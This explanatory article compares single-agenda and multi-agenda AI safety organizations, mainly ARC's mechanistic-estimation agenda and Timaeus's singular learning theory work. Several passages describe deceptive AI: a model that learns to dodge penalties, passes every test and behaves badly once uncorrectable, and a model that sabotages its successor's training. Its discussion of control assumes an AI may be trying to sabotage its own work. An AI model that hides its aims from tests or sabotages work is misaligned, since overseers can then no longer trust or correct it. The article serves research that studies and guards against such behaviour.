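# Single-agenda and multi-agenda AI safety research organizations

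## What makes an organization single-agenda or multi-agenda

An AI safety research organization studies how to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious unintended harm. Many are small nonprofits, a few are companies or government bodies, and the large AI developers also run their own safety teams. Those teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of five large developers, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third annual survey by the research consultancy Arb Research. The whole technical field had roughly 70 organizations and university groups in 2025, with perhaps 600 full-time people. The headcount depends heavily on what counts as safety work. Arb Research guesses that the developers' teams who adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training amount to more than 500 people by themselves.

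Philanthropists pay for much of the independent research. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, appears most often among them, and smaller donors such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund back several of the same lines of work. Governments also pay for research. Britain's AI Security Institute hires its own researchers and funds others. Investors put money into start-ups that hope to sell what they learn. The source of the money matters because donors and shareholders may want different things from a research group whose main idea has stopped working.

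Such a group usually works on a research agenda, a connected set of problems that people pursue because they expect solving them to make AI safer by some stated route. Interpretability, for example, is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs. Its route to safety is roughly that if researchers could read a model's internal workings, they could notice deception even when the model's answers looked fine, and could then retrain the model or keep it out of use. Every agenda also rests on a bet, an assumption that must be true for the work to succeed. For interpretability, the bet is that large networks have an internal order that people can understand, with whatever tools they build, early enough to act on it.

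In a single-agenda organization, most researchers do work that depends on the same assumption. A multi-agenda organization runs several agendas under one management, and those agendas rest on different assumptions. The difference is one of degree. An institute with twenty researchers is single-agenda if eighteen of them would need a new subject should a shared assumption prove false, whatever the other two are doing. If only four would, it is multi-agenda. If eleven would, either label is arguable, and giving the number is more useful than choosing a label.

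Counting projects is a poor substitute for this test. Five teams with five methods may all rely on the same assumption, which makes their projects likely to fail together. The institute is then less diversified than its list of projects makes it look.

### Four breadths of bet

Bets also differ in how much must fail before an organization has nothing left to do. Among the seven organizations compared here, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group, has the narrowest bet, a single conjecture. ARC is trying to show that a formal but defeasible account of a network, which it calls a heuristic explanation, can predict the network's behaviour without running it many times. Someone could in principle find a counterexample, which would also invalidate most of the work that presupposes the conjecture.

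The nonprofit Timaeus bases its research on singular learning theory (SLT), which relates what a model learns to the geometry of its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. A theory can have several uses, so a poor result on one problem doesn't rule out the others. Timaeus would be in serious trouble only if SLT proved to be of little use for large networks in general.

Goodfire, a company with outside investors, focuses on a whole field, interpretability, so it can survive the failure of a single method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose 2025 output Arb Research lists, had put effort into sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate, recognizable features. The team published negative results on practical tasks, announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, and continued its interpretability work by other means.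 Those results would have been a much bigger setback for a group that worked only on sparse autoencoders.

The organizations with the broadest focus commit to a problem and try several methods of solving it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, works this way by choice, while the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) does so because its government mandate covers many risks. An experiment can't refute a problem, so such an organization runs out of work only if the problem goes away or every available method proves useless.

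The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the seven, and Redwood Research are harder to classify because their research changed direction. Both started with one main approach, found it disappointing, and changed course. An organization's breadth can change over time, so its classification as single-agenda or multi-agenda applies to a particular year.

Few results count against a broad bet. ARC could learn from one proof that it was wrong, but it is hard to say what finding would persuade an institute with a mandate to make AI secure that it should stop. One remedy is a stopping rule, a result stated in advance that would lead an organization to drop an agenda. Such a rule is easier to write for a narrow bet, though an organization may still not write one.

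### How many agendas there are

The survey by Arb Research is probably the fullest public account of AI safety research agendas. It sorts work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025 into about 70 agendas and links to some 800 papers and posts, up from about 300 in the 2024 edition and 200 in 2023. The reviewers explain the increase by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown", and they estimate the field's growth at around 20 per cent a year, which is far too little to account for the increase on its own.

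The agendas vary widely in size. The reviewers estimate that the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme about intelligent agents, has three full-time people, while testing what models can do has more than a hundred. The table gives their figures for some agendas that involve the organizations compared here. The staff estimates count everyone in the field who works on an agenda, not just the staff of one organization.

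| Agenda | Organizations involved | Estimated full-time staff, whole field | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | ARC | 1–10 | 5 |
| Learning dynamics | Timaeus | 10–50 | 14 |
| Control | Redwood Research, UK AI Security Institute | 5–50 | 22 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | UK AI Security Institute | 5–10 | 4 |
| Lie and deception detectors | FAR.AI, UK AI Security Institute | 10–50 | 11 |
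| Capability evaluations | UK AI Security Institute | 100+ | 34 |

(Control means getting useful work out of an AI system on the assumption that it may be trying to sabotage that work. Asymptotic guarantees are proofs that a safety procedure would succeed given enough data, training and computing power.)

How many organizations work on an agenda is a separate question from how many agendas an organization has, and it may matter more for the field. Arb Research names only ARC's people under heuristic explanations, so that agenda would probably come close to ending if ARC closed. For control, it lists Redwood, the UK institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the agenda would survive the loss of any one of them.

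The British institute is involved in the widest range of agendas. The reviewers list it as working on four (control, asymptotic guarantees, capability evaluations and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a human can judge), and list it, or the British government through it, as a funder of ten. Timaeus also appears under more than one agenda. Jesse Hoogland is listed with Timaeus under learning dynamics, and again under data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, and data filtering, which removes harmful material before training. Timaeus looks diversified if we count agendas but much less so if we count bets, since its work in these areas draws largely on SLT.

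Arb Research's survey has about fourteen entries on interpretability but names the company Goodfire only once, as a funder of work on matching a network's internals to a causal model that people can understand. The reviewers grouped researchers and papers by agenda, so anyone who wants to know what a given organization does has to gather its work from separate entries.

The survey's website also groups the same agendas by problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) takes thirteen problems from a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad and gives the number of agendas that could help with each. Twenty-nine address the risk that a system learns a goal in training that leads it astray in new situations. Twenty-six address the risk that a superintelligent system fools its human supervisors, and 24 address the difficulty of specifying human values. None address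 the problem that any plan good enough to avert catastrophe might be too complex for people to understand. The counts add up to 128, which means that many agendas appear several times.

ARC's and Timaeus's agendas are both among the 29, along with methods unrelated to either. An organization that wanted to try several approaches to that problem would have many to choose from, and the field can diversify even if no single organization does. It is less clear how reassuring the counts are, because the reviewers guessed at what each agenda would achieve if it succeeded and did not estimate how likely success is.

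### How far to trust the map

The reviewers say they spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. They used only public information and did not collect funding figures, so a reader can learn that a donor supports an agenda but rarely how much it gives. They left out policy, misuse, and most work on limiting what AI systems can do. They also admit to favouring "legible" research, the sort that already yields papers. This probably biases the review against an organization that has spent two years on a hard theoretical question and has little to show yet.

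Ten acquaintances in the field read the draft, and the reviewers asked fifty technical researchers to check the parts they knew, but errors still got through. A reader from AE Studio, a company with a safety research team, reported that the entry on its work gave three real papers invented titles and cited a critique that did not seem to exist. The reader suspected a language model was responsible. Arb Research had used language models for sorting and formatting, and said it supervised them closely. The entry now has the right titles. One bad entry does not discredit a survey of 70, but the reader could not tell how many others had the same fault, so a single line of the survey is not enough to support an argument.

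The figure of 70 is partly a matter of taste. Arb Research defines an agenda as "an abstraction spanning multiple papers and organisations in a messy many-to-many relation". The papers may share a method, an aim, or just a leader and a circle of collaborators. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* (2025) describes the taxonomy as specific to its year, and the top-level division had already changed since 2024. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI who calls it imperfect and likely biased, puts inverse reinforcement learning (inferring someone's goals from their behaviour) and constitutional AI (training a model against written principles) under one heading. The shallow review keeps them apart, so an organization that did both would have two agendas in the shallow review but one in the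 other taxonomy. The definition above is based on bets for this reason.

### The trade-off, and why the evidence is thin

The argument for concentrating on one agenda is that hard problems benefit from years of attention by people who share a vocabulary and can check each other's work, and that a group with one clear idea can tell applicants exactly what they would be joining. The argument against it is that if the agenda fails, the organization loses most of its reason to exist and its managers have no other agenda to move staff to. A multi-agenda organization can move people, money or computing power from one agenda to another, but it loses output when researchers leave a subject they know for one they do not. Its managers also have to judge several subjects at once, some of which they may understand poorly. The cases may show how large these effects are in practice.

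It is hard to credit any success to breadth alone, because seven organizations is a small sample and they also differ in size, age and funding source. Six of the seven were founded in 2021 or later. Theoretical research can easily take longer than that to succeed or fail, so some of the most interesting outcomes have not happened yet.

Most of what anyone knows about these organizations also comes from the organizations themselves. They choose which results to publish and how to describe a change of direction. Without a stopping rule on record, outsiders have difficulty distinguishing a wise change of direction from a failure described favorably. Independent criticism would help, but Arb Research found technical critiques somewhat rare and thinks it missed many of those that exist. Arb Research is not entirely independent either, since Coefficient Giving paid for its survey and also funds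 many of the agendas the survey covers.

The survey lists about 70 agendas and a "graveyard" of only two that the reviewers know to be inactive. It also has a short list of groups that were active but published nothing that year. It seems much more likely that AI safety agendas mostly end without an announcement, as people take other jobs and the next year's taxonomy drops the heading, than that they hardly ever end, which would be remarkable for speculative research. Accounts of how a bet turned out therefore come disproportionately from people whose organization was still around to publish one, and single-agenda groups that failed completely are the most likely to be missing.

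## ARC: one conjecture about explaining neural networks

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 and returned to run it in the second half of 2026. His announcement, *Returning to ARC* (2026), is also the plainest statement so far of what the organization is betting on. Jacob Hilton remains vice-president of research, and Christiano still works one day a week for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

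Christiano wants ARC to solve a problem that arises in ordinary training. Developers penalize bad behaviour when they see it, and he fears that this may mostly teach a model to avoid the penalty. A capable enough model could then behave well in every test and badly once nobody could correct it. More tests wouldn't help much, because the model would pass those too. ARC would like to work out what a network would do when nobody could correct it by analysing the network itself.

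### From an explanation to a better training objective

The plan is to first find a mechanistic explanation of why a network does well in training, one derived from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than from observing its answers. Researchers would then use the explanation to predict how the network will behave on inputs unlike those it trained on. Finally, they would build those predictions into the training objective, so that training reduces the estimated chance of a catastrophe as well as ordinary errors.

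The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, describes what this would require. Software would monitor the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it formed. This record would serve as "advice" to an estimator, a program that uses the network's weights to estimate some quantity of interest, such as the probability that the model sabotages the training of its successor. Developers would keep training until the estimate was acceptably small.

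ARC's reason for watching training instead of examining the finished network comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm that well, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore hopes to identify the structure as it forms. The practical drawback is that a developer who only wanted to adjust an old model would have no record of how it formed.

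The resulting explanation would be a mathematical object, probably a huge one for a large model. People would use the estimator to get numbers from it rather than read it themselves. ARC used to call such an account a "heuristic explanation" and now more often calls it a "mechanistic estimate", which emphasizes the number produced.

ARC admits that it has no exact definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View* illustrates the rule with a question in number theory, whether the numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find 530 of the even kind and 470 of the odd. A pollster would conclude that the even kind leads by about 6 percentage points overall. A mechanistic estimate is based on the presumption that the two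 kinds balance and that one number gives no information about the next, so it includes a surplus of 60 among the numbers we checked and none among the rest. If the presumption is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, but ARC claims that there will then be a further argument that explains the error and corrects the estimate.

### Two rare conditions

This could matter for safety because random testing can miss rare combinations of conditions. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two conditions hold at once, and each holds on 1 input in 1,000. A tester who runs 10,000 random inputs will see each condition about ten times. If the conditions are independent, they occur together on 1 input in 1,000,000, so the tester has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing them together. In that case, the tester can conclude only that the joint rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, which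 is 300 times the true rate.

A mechanistic estimator would derive the two rates from the weights, multiply them to get a first estimate of 1 in 1,000,000, and then check for reasons to revise it. If an earlier part of the network feeds into both conditions, so that when one holds, the other holds 1 time in 50, the estimate rises twentyfold, to 1 in 50,000. Ten thousand samples would still include no joint case about 82 per cent of the time, so the tester would probably be unable to tell the dangerous model from the safer one.

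*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a visitor with a background in statistical physics, gives an example in which catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each rarer than 1 in 10 billion, so its probability is below 10⁻³⁰. Nobody could check that by running the model. The estimate depends on the conditions being independent, but if training has produced a deceptive model, its parts probably work together. Most of ARC's difficulty lies in finding out when such probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

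### What has to be true, and Christiano's odds

Christiano says the plan rests mainly on two assumptions. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. For example, simulated billiard balls may drift to one side of the table and puzzle the programmer, but someone eventually works out why, and the analysis roughly agrees with the experiment. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. ARC extends it to neural networks, which Christiano regards as far more complicated than other computations but not different in kind. He thinks this is very likely right.

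Christiano is much less confident of the other assumption, that people can find the explanations with reasonable effort. Mathematicians have mostly managed to explain by hand the surprising phenomena they discovered by hand, but gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step, now discovers far more intricate ones. ARC hopes that a similar automated search could find the explanations with not much more effort than it took to find the behaviour. He puts the chance of this at less than 50-50.

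Unlike the claim that explanations always exist, tractability could fail without any counterexample, if nobody ever finds an efficient enough way to search for explanations. By Christiano's own odds, ARC is more likely to fail this way, and it would be much harder to say when the failure had happened.

The "matching sampling principle" is a measurable version of ARC's hopes. The conjecture is that for any given amount of computing power, some mechanistic procedure, with suitable advice, will estimate a quantity at least as accurately as random sampling does. Accuracy here is measured by mean squared error, the average squared gap between estimate and truth. Sampling is harder to match than it may sound, because it works on any network, however complicated, and improves steadily with more computing power.

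Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about their behaviour that sampling cannot. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. He had just chosen to lead the organization when he made these estimates, and he published no calculation behind them. They do seem consistent with each other. If the whole 0.4-point reduction came from the 10 per cent chance of success, success would have to lower the risk by about 4 points, which fits his view that it would help a lot.

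He presents ARC as a backup. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single alternative if they do. Replying to readers, he said one of the main arguments against joining ARC is that developers might apply existing methods badly even in the other 70 to 80 per cent of cases, where those methods could work in principle. A technical person could therefore reasonably choose to work on improving how they are applied.

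### Results so far

ARC's most direct attempt to estimate rare behaviour used small language models. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports that a method inspired by heuristic explanations estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling. It did not beat red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that provoke the output, on these models, though ARC points out that red-teaming fails in some theoretical cases. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, says that the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

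Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) released some of those simpler networks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while the largest language models may have trillions, and each has learned an elementary task. ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | State of ARC's explanation |
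|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about 1 time in 13,000 | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions within which the output follows a simple linear formula. They checked the regions one at a time and deduced an error rate very close to the measured one. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. They also applied a stricter test, surprise accounting, which adds up the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained or has to take as given. The total was about 40 bits, which is plausibly about as much selection as training needed to produce the network, so the researchers say they understand it fully.

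The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this kind of checking soon becomes useless. On the 32-parameter network, approximate symmetries saved enough work to make the estimate roughly as efficient as sampling. On the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out approximately what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest with one item left out. Using this idea, they built a network by hand that gets 99 per cent right. They could not turn the idea into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and they say that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

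Christiano says in *Returning to ARC* that ARC cannot yet succeed even for the simplest networks. This is consistent with the complete explanation of the 10-parameter network if he means a general method that would work without researchers studying each network separately.

An outside commenter in the same discussion disputes that the problem is still open, saying that a tool called ATLAS calculates the exact accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights. The commenter has kept the code private and posted a summary written by a language model, and nobody there confirmed the claim. According to the summary, the tool's result matches a random-sampling estimate exactly to six decimal places. Random sampling has its own error, so an exact match suggests that the tool may have used the same samples, which would not count as a mechanistic estimate.

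ARC has also studied networks with random weights and no training. It reasons that trained networks have all the complexity of random ones plus whatever training adds, so a theory that fails on random networks is unlikely to work on trained ones. Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues at ARC developed a method for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of network in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. The method starts from statistics of the inputs (their average, their spread and finer features) and calculates how each layer changes them. For wide networks, this estimates the average output with less computation than sampling. According to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the method breaks down as the number of layers grows.

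The challenge invited outsiders to do better by submitting an algorithm that takes the weights of a random network and predicts its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd, the platform that runs the contest with ARC, allows sampling, mechanistic methods and mixtures of the two. ARC said in advance that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. In the warm-up round, which used networks with 8 hidden layers, the leading entries looked to ARC like variants of its own method with learned components added.

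The first prize round, which used 32 layers, had the opposite result. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling. This did not refute ARC's prediction, which concerned the best possible algorithm, because contestants may not have found that algorithm in about six weeks. But it is some evidence against the prediction, because they were competing for $50,000 in prizes and could use language models as much as they liked.

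One contestant's account suggests that poor execution is not the only thing holding back the standard formula-based method. *predicting a network without running* (2026), by a security engineer who says he came 133rd out of 311, describes a team that replaced the method's approximations with the true values and found that it would still have finished only about fifth. In his own tests, formulas and sampling performed almost equally well at the network size used in that round, with formulas gaining as networks get wider and sampling gaining as they get deeper. The account is informal and mostly second-hand, but it agrees with what ARC and AIcrowd say about depth.

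For the second round, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, explicitly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. This makes sense if the aim is to collect ideas about mechanistic estimation, but a win for such methods would be weaker evidence than a win at 32 layers because they already did well on wide networks. AIcrowd set a closing date of 17 October 2026 and offered another $100,000.

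ARC's whole plan depends on turning the structure that training adds to a network into advice, and random networks leave out this step. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Its author writes that good toy examples would be a big win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. In 2025, with ARC's support, he published a series of posts on the obstacles the agenda faces, and ARC's blog directs readers to them. He thinks the ambitious plan has roughly zero chance of working, but that the attempt may well produce some useful technique.

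Matolcsi doubts that everything has an explanation, even in mathematics. His most awkward example for ARC is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four, one can fill a square grid of that size with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument for it and found none. ARC therefore more or less has to think that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed the argument. This one case proves little, since someone may still find the argument, and for the same reason it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample to ARC's conjecture.

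Matolcsi's biggest worry is about what he calls empirical regularities. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared together in its training data, and nothing inside the network explains the fact further. An explanation has to accept some facts like this without explaining them. But if it can also accept in this way that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, it is worthless for safety, because the same is true of a deceptive model. Matolcsi could not see how ARC would decide which facts an explanation may accept. Another ARC researcher came to agree with him that no realistic application could avoid the problem, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

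Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed and that it now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. ARC's earlier overview had listed the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess as a regularity that might have no deeper explanation. ARC would now want to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing out many games. It would accept facts without explanation only if they were about data from the outside world, and would prefer simple ones, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a procedure that strongly prefers simplicity would not adopt it as a starting point.

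*A Mike's-Eye View* gives a reason for treating the two kinds of fact differently. Developers can learn only by measuring how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice. Training has shaped the model's weights to look good to developers, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way, so they can trust these measurements. ARC has spent very little time on the details.

Matolcsi also asked how an automated search would select what to explain. A model may represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity accounts for both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network involved in planning a deception. ARC had listed this "capacity allocation" as an unsolved subproblem. Christiano says the new plan mostly avoids the need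 for it. ARC would look for one explanation, roughly the same size as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned, and would capture the remaining details by using more computing power on each estimate. Some choice remains about which facts about the outside world to model.

These replies remove an inconsistency, but they leave ARC with more to explain. ARC used to be able to say that some behaviour needed no explanation, and it has given that up for purely computational systems. Christiano acknowledges that the agenda now looks a lot more ambitious, but argues that the difficulty has moved to the early steps, where failure will be easier to see. Matolcsi, the person best placed to judge the replies, declined to do so because he was no longer close enough to the work.

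He had said, however, that he would be extremely surprised if ARC produced a single method that explained several networks doing different elementary tasks, and that he would then have some hope for realistic cases. AlgZoo contains networks of this kind, but ARC does not yet have such a method.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that even a complete account of a network's computations would not tell anyone which of its actions are acceptable, because that depends on what people want and on the circumstances. Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano offers a partial answer, which is to use the estimator to predict human judgement, such as how likely an incident is to look horribly wrong to someone who investigated it. He admits that this fails if the model can fool the investigator. *A Mike's-Eye View* argues that the question of what to align a system to is the most neglected part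 of the agenda.

### What would make ARC stop

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) once had an evaluations team, ARC Evals, which worked on testing AI systems and later became a separate organization, METR. ARC's website now directs visitors looking for ARC Evals to METR. By Matolcsi's account, the two groups' work had been completely separate and they had shared an organization for convenience, so the split probably changed little in the theorists' daily work. But it left ARC much more exposed if its theory fails, because its remaining research depends on one conjecture. Evaluations don't require anyone to explain a network's internals, so ARC could have carried on with them even if the theory had failed.

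On its website, ARC says it expects to stay with similar theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about their tractability or grows enough to branch out. In the long run it foresees some empirical research, collaboration with AI companies, forecasting and policy. None of these possibilities is a second agenda that ARC's researchers could move to next year. The website text also appears to predate Christiano's return. In his announcement, Christiano commits to the core agenda for the next six months and asks for staff to expand it.

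ARC has changed its methods often. It dropped most of the approaches in its early work on getting models to report what they know. It has mostly set aside its attempt to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, and its experiments have moved from small language models to tiny trained networks to random ones. These changes could be seen as a sensible search for a problem simple enough to solve first, or as a retreat. If ARC masters random networks and then returns to trained ones, that would support the first reading.

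Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training. This is a real commitment, since a method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training would be useless for the largest models. But it applies only to individual methods, so ARC could discard one after another for years without questioning the bet behind them. He also says the bet is now specific and falsifiable, and that if ARC fails, it has a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months, some time in 2027.

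ARC does not seem to have published a stopping rule for the agenda as a whole, although it has most of what it would need to write one. The AlgZoo release sets a precise task, matching random sampling on the 432-parameter network, and explains how to measure success. Christiano has given a time frame. But nobody at ARC has publicly said that failing the task within that time would end the agenda, or what its researchers would do next.

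## Timaeus: one mathematical theory applied to several problems

Timaeus started in October 2023 with a core team of three, a $142,000 grant and an agenda established by Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. By February 2025 it had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. In the summer of 2026 it merged into Resolution, a new and much larger nonprofit.

Timaeus's projects all drew on singular learning theory (SLT), so its researchers could move from a stalled project to another without learning new mathematics. How well this protected them against stalled projects depends on what else the projects had in common.

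### Why a flatter minimum can win

Sumio Watanabe founded SLT as a branch of Bayesian statistics. Classical statistics often assumes that each setting of a model's parameters gives different predictions. This assumption fails for neural networks because many settings of their weights compute the same function. The AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces SLT as a theory broad enough to cover neural networks.

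A Bayesian learner starts with some belief in every possible setting of the weights and shifts it towards the settings that predict the data well. To find out which region of settings ends up with the most belief, one compares the regions' free energies. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give a formula which, without its smaller terms, is

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss at the best point in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The term nL penalizes bad predictions, and λ log n penalizes complexity. A region's share of the belief is proportional to e^(−F), so a region with a lower F gets a larger share.

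The learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. When λ is small, this volume shrinks slowly, so the weights can change a good deal without raising the loss much. SLT researchers consider such a solution simple.

Take a model with a single weight, w, whose best value is 0, and suppose it has 10,000 training examples. If the excess loss is w², keeping it below 0.0001 means keeping w between −0.01 and 0.01. That range is proportional to the square root of the tolerance, so λ is 1/2 and the complexity cost is half of log 10,000, or about 4.6. If the excess loss is w⁴, the minimum is flatter and any w between −0.1 and 0.1 will do. In that case λ is 1/4 and the cost is about 2.3. If both minima fit the data equally well, the flatter one gets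 about ten times as much of the belief. (The formula is approximate, but doing the integrals exactly only changes the ratio to 10.2.)

The flatter minimum can be favored even when it fits slightly worse. Suppose its loss is higher by 0.0002 per example. Over 10,000 examples the extra loss adds up to 2, which is less than its advantage of 2.3 in complexity. Over 20,000 examples the extra loss is 4 and the advantage is only about 2.5, so the sharper minimum is favored. The switch comes at just under 12,000 examples. SLT researchers call a sudden shift of belief like this a Bayesian phase transition.

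The number of weights is a poor guide to complexity in this sense. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of two weights that matter only through their sum. An increase in one can cancel a decrease in the other, so λ is 1/2, the same as for one ordinary weight.

For a real network, researchers have to estimate λ near the trained weights, a value they call the local learning coefficient. They run a noisy version of training that starts from those weights and penalizes moving far from them, and record how much the loss rises on average.

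### From the formula to safer AI

Two models can pass the same tests with different internal algorithms and then behave differently in a new situation. Timaeus wants developers to be able to tell such models apart and to choose which one they get. Its researchers think that the training data shape the geometry of the loss, that this geometry guides training, and that training determines the algorithms. If so, developers might be able to infer the algorithms from the geometry, and eventually select data that produce the right ones.

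This works only if several assumptions hold. The formula describes an ideal learner that considers every setting of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the match between the two is a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. They also assume that a model's internal mechanisms are reflected in the geometry around its weights, a view they call structural Bayesianism. The estimates must also be accurate for very large models, and changes to the data must alter the mechanisms that matter for safety, such as whatever makes a model honest when nobody is checking.

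Even then, developers would need other research to decide what behaviour to aim for. SLT might show them when and where to intervene in training, but Resolution concedes in its launch post, written partly by Timaeus's leaders, that SLT "cannot itself provide the full picture".

### Stages of learning in small models

Timaeus first focused on how models change during training, an approach it called developmental interpretability. The founders expected important structures to form in phase transitions. If evaluators could detect these transitions, they might be able to stop a dangerous capability from developing. The founding announcement included the strongest critique Timaeus knew of, which was that nobody could say how common phase transitions were or whether they were a good target for alignment work.

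A commenter on the announcement doubted that anyone had found a true phase transition in a network of realistic size. Many networks have an S-shaped loss curve, but this may only mean that several components are learning together. A member of the group agreed that a sudden fall in loss differs from a Bayesian phase transition, and said the link between them isn't obvious. One can look for a link by checking whether the later state has a higher learning coefficient, as it should if the model has become more accurate but less simple. The researcher was reasonably confident that Bayesian transitions occur beyond toy networks, but acknowledged that nobody had established this.

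In 2024, Hoogland, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues looked for stages in the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters over 50,000 steps. They estimated the learning coefficient throughout training, which revealed boundaries between stages that the loss curve could hide. Timaeus reports five stages, which matched patterns in the training text such as common word pairs and, later, repeated phrases. Murfet, a co-author, summarizes the result as showing that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerges in discrete stages. A follow-up study estimated the coefficient separately for each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. It found that the heads took on distinct roles, and that some specialized in computer code or ordinary prose.

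These experiments show that the learning coefficient is a sensitive measure, at least in small models, but not that competition between regions of different free energy caused the changes.

Liam Carroll and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the cause. They trained small transformers to predict the next output in sequences of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule. A model can do this by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any such rule, or by memorizing the rules used in training and identifying which one applies. Timaeus reports that models trained on few rules memorized them, while those trained on many learned ridge regression. Models trained on an intermediate number first learned ridge regression and later switched to memorization.

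The estimated learning coefficient of the memorizing solution rose with the number of rules, which suggests an explanation in terms of free energy. Ridge regression is favored early because it is simpler, and memorization is favored once its better fit to the training rules outweighs its complexity. With enough rules, memorization is too complex to be favored at all. This one trade-off accounts for all three outcomes, which is probably the best evidence for the theory from this period. But the researchers were explaining a pattern they had already observed in a toy problem. Also, the n in the formula is the number of examples shown to an ideal learner, not the number of steps in a training run.

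### From measuring a model to choosing its data

During 2025, Timaeus moved from measuring each model with a single number to much finer measurements. Timaeus' *Latest News* lists a September paper by Kreer and colleagues on Bayesian influence functions and an October paper by Lee and colleagues on influence at different stages of training. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had more weight. The usual calculation needs second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation for a large network. The Bayesian version instead samples many slightly altered copies of the trained network. If the copies that do worse on a training example also tend to do worse on a test question, giving the example more weight should improve the answer to that question.

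Timaeus also measures how particular parts of a model respond to a shift in the data, and calls these responses susceptibilities. It calls the whole set of instruments spectroscopy, after the way physicists work out a material's structure from the light it gives off. Gordon and colleagues (2026) grouped pieces of text by their susceptibilities in a model with 14 million parameters. Wang and Murfet report that half of the groups matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a model with 70 million parameters. Agreement between two very different methods is some evidence that both detect something real. The unmatched half could be structure that sparse autoencoders miss, or noise.

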